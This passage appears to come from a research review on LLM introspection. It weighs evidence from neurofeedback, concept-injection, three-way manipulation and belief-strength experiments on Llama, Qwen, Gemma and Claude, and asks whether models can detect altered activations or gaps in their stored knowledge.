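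They found that the neurofeedback task fails the first condition. To remove the connection with morality, they shuffled the moral labels before using them to find the direction w. The shuffled labels still define a direction in the hidden states, but one with no obvious meaning. Llama's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label. For the first principal component, they trained a simple classifier on the vectors that represent the input tokens before any layer has processed them. The classifier matched or beat Llama's predictions from the same number of examples.

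The classifier result is stronger evidence against introspection than the shuffled-label result. Anyone with a copy of the model could in principle calculate its hidden states from the input, so the strength of the evidence depends on how much work an outsider has to do, and here a method that took very little work was enough. The shuffled-label result is weaker evidence because an arbitrary direction may be hard to learn from examples even for a model that can monitor it. Li and colleagues had already found that directions with little variation were harder to report.

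*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), by Singh and colleagues, reports a similar result for stored facts. It tests whether models can report the relative strength of a learned fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and a false claim in the prompt, such as that the capital is Rome. Models had to sort these strengths into three groups. Llama 3 70B chose the right group for the learned fact 46% of the time. A classifier that received only the input vectors for "France" and "Rome", and therefore had no information about the conflict, reached 50%. It may have relied on how common the names are.

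The paper on belief strength also reports that injecting the false answer changes the model's reports in the expected direction. Singh and colleagues reply that this shows only that the representation influences the output. If the model estimates the strengths from the names, changing its representation of a name will also change the estimate.

### Altered activations and odd inputs

Concept injection meets the first condition by design, since nothing in the text reveals the injection. Singh and colleagues object that "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. They therefore added trials with an odd input but no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and wanted to relate everything to it.

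When the only choices were an injected thought and no intervention, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected injections with few false alarms on ordinary trials, much as Claude had. But they also classified many of the odd prompts as injections. This second result is hard to interpret because a model that detects the strange instruction has no accurate option.

The researchers then added a third choice, that the text had been manipulated. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose the injected thought, while Qwen tended to report no intervention. Gemma 3 27B also failed to distinguish the two kinds of manipulation, although it had largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two choices. This is good evidence that these models do not recognise injections as such.

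This failure does not settle whether the models monitor themselves. A person may notice a strange thought without knowing whether it came from a remark they overheard, and Singh and colleagues accept that a real monitor could likewise miss the source of a state. Success would not have proved second-order computation either, because a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state exceeds a certain length could detect many injections without representing anything about its own processing. Singh and colleagues therefore call for evidence about mechanisms as well as accuracy, and cite the study of Gemma's gates as a first step.

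The researchers who ran the injection experiments accept much of this. Lindsey suggested that models might detect injections by noticing activations that are unexpected in the context. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues say that their results show concept-specific reporting of interventions, not second-order monitoring, and that they have not tested whether their signal distinguishes injections from odd inputs. But they dispute Singh and colleagues' finding that Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported an injection. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiments, the same model reached an accuracy of 79% to 94% when the prompt included any of their documents.

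The circuit in Gemma responds to some concepts far more than others, detecting "trees" 97% of the time and "monuments" never, which also complicates the idea of a general alarm. Whether this counts as introspection depends on the definition, because the circuit monitors hidden states but may represent only a mismatch.

### Replication across models

Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated the existing injection experiments on a wide range of models. He also examined how the results relate to models' tendency to deny having mental states, and tested how far the results could be explained without introspection. He calls the overall picture "fairly messy". He thinks these other factors can produce much of the appearance of introspection and generally weaken the case for it, but do not rule it out.

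Only their makers can examine the most plausible candidates for built-in self-monitoring, because an injection requires access to the hidden states. Outsiders cannot check whether Claude detects injections in the same way as Llama or Qwen. Shiller argues that researchers with such access should now have to show that their models are different. That seems reasonable, because open models have reproduced the main pattern of hits without false alarms, and the three-way test shows that this pattern can occur in models that cannot identify an injection. Anthropic could run the three-way test on Claude.

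### What detection could show about stored facts

A model that detects injected concepts can report an unusual hidden state without any hint in the text, even though it has no component built for that purpose. This does not mean the model can determine whether its weights hold a particular fact. An injection changes the hidden state h but not the stored knowledge M, so an ordinary predictor, g(h), can detect it.

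Suppose a researcher injects the concept "Indian Ocean" while a model considers where the Java Trench is. A perfect detector would report the injection whether or not the model had learned the trench's location. If the researcher injects nothing and the model answers "Pacific Ocean" because of a false association, the detector may report nothing, since the error is a normal product of the weights. Cheang and colleagues found that the hidden states behind such errors largely overlap with those behind correct answers.

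The prefill test comes closer to judging an answer, because the model compares a word with what it had represented beforehand. But this comparison only shows whether the answer was the model's own. A model that was already going to output "Pacific Ocean" would accept those words as intended, even if they were the wrong answer.

The average difference between the injected concepts that Gemma detected easily and those it often missed pointed towards words such as "facts" and "knowledge", and away from "confused" and "ambiguous". The researchers suggest that this direction may reflect something like confidence, but they did not test whether it helps the model recognise a gap in what it knows.

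A direct test would change the stored facts instead of the activations. Fu and colleagues did this by editing the model's weights, and its untrained judgement was then near chance. The injection studies suggest that a model can carry a clear signal in its late layers and still answer "no". Reading those layers after a weight edit could therefore show whether the model fails to register its new knowledge or only fails to report it.
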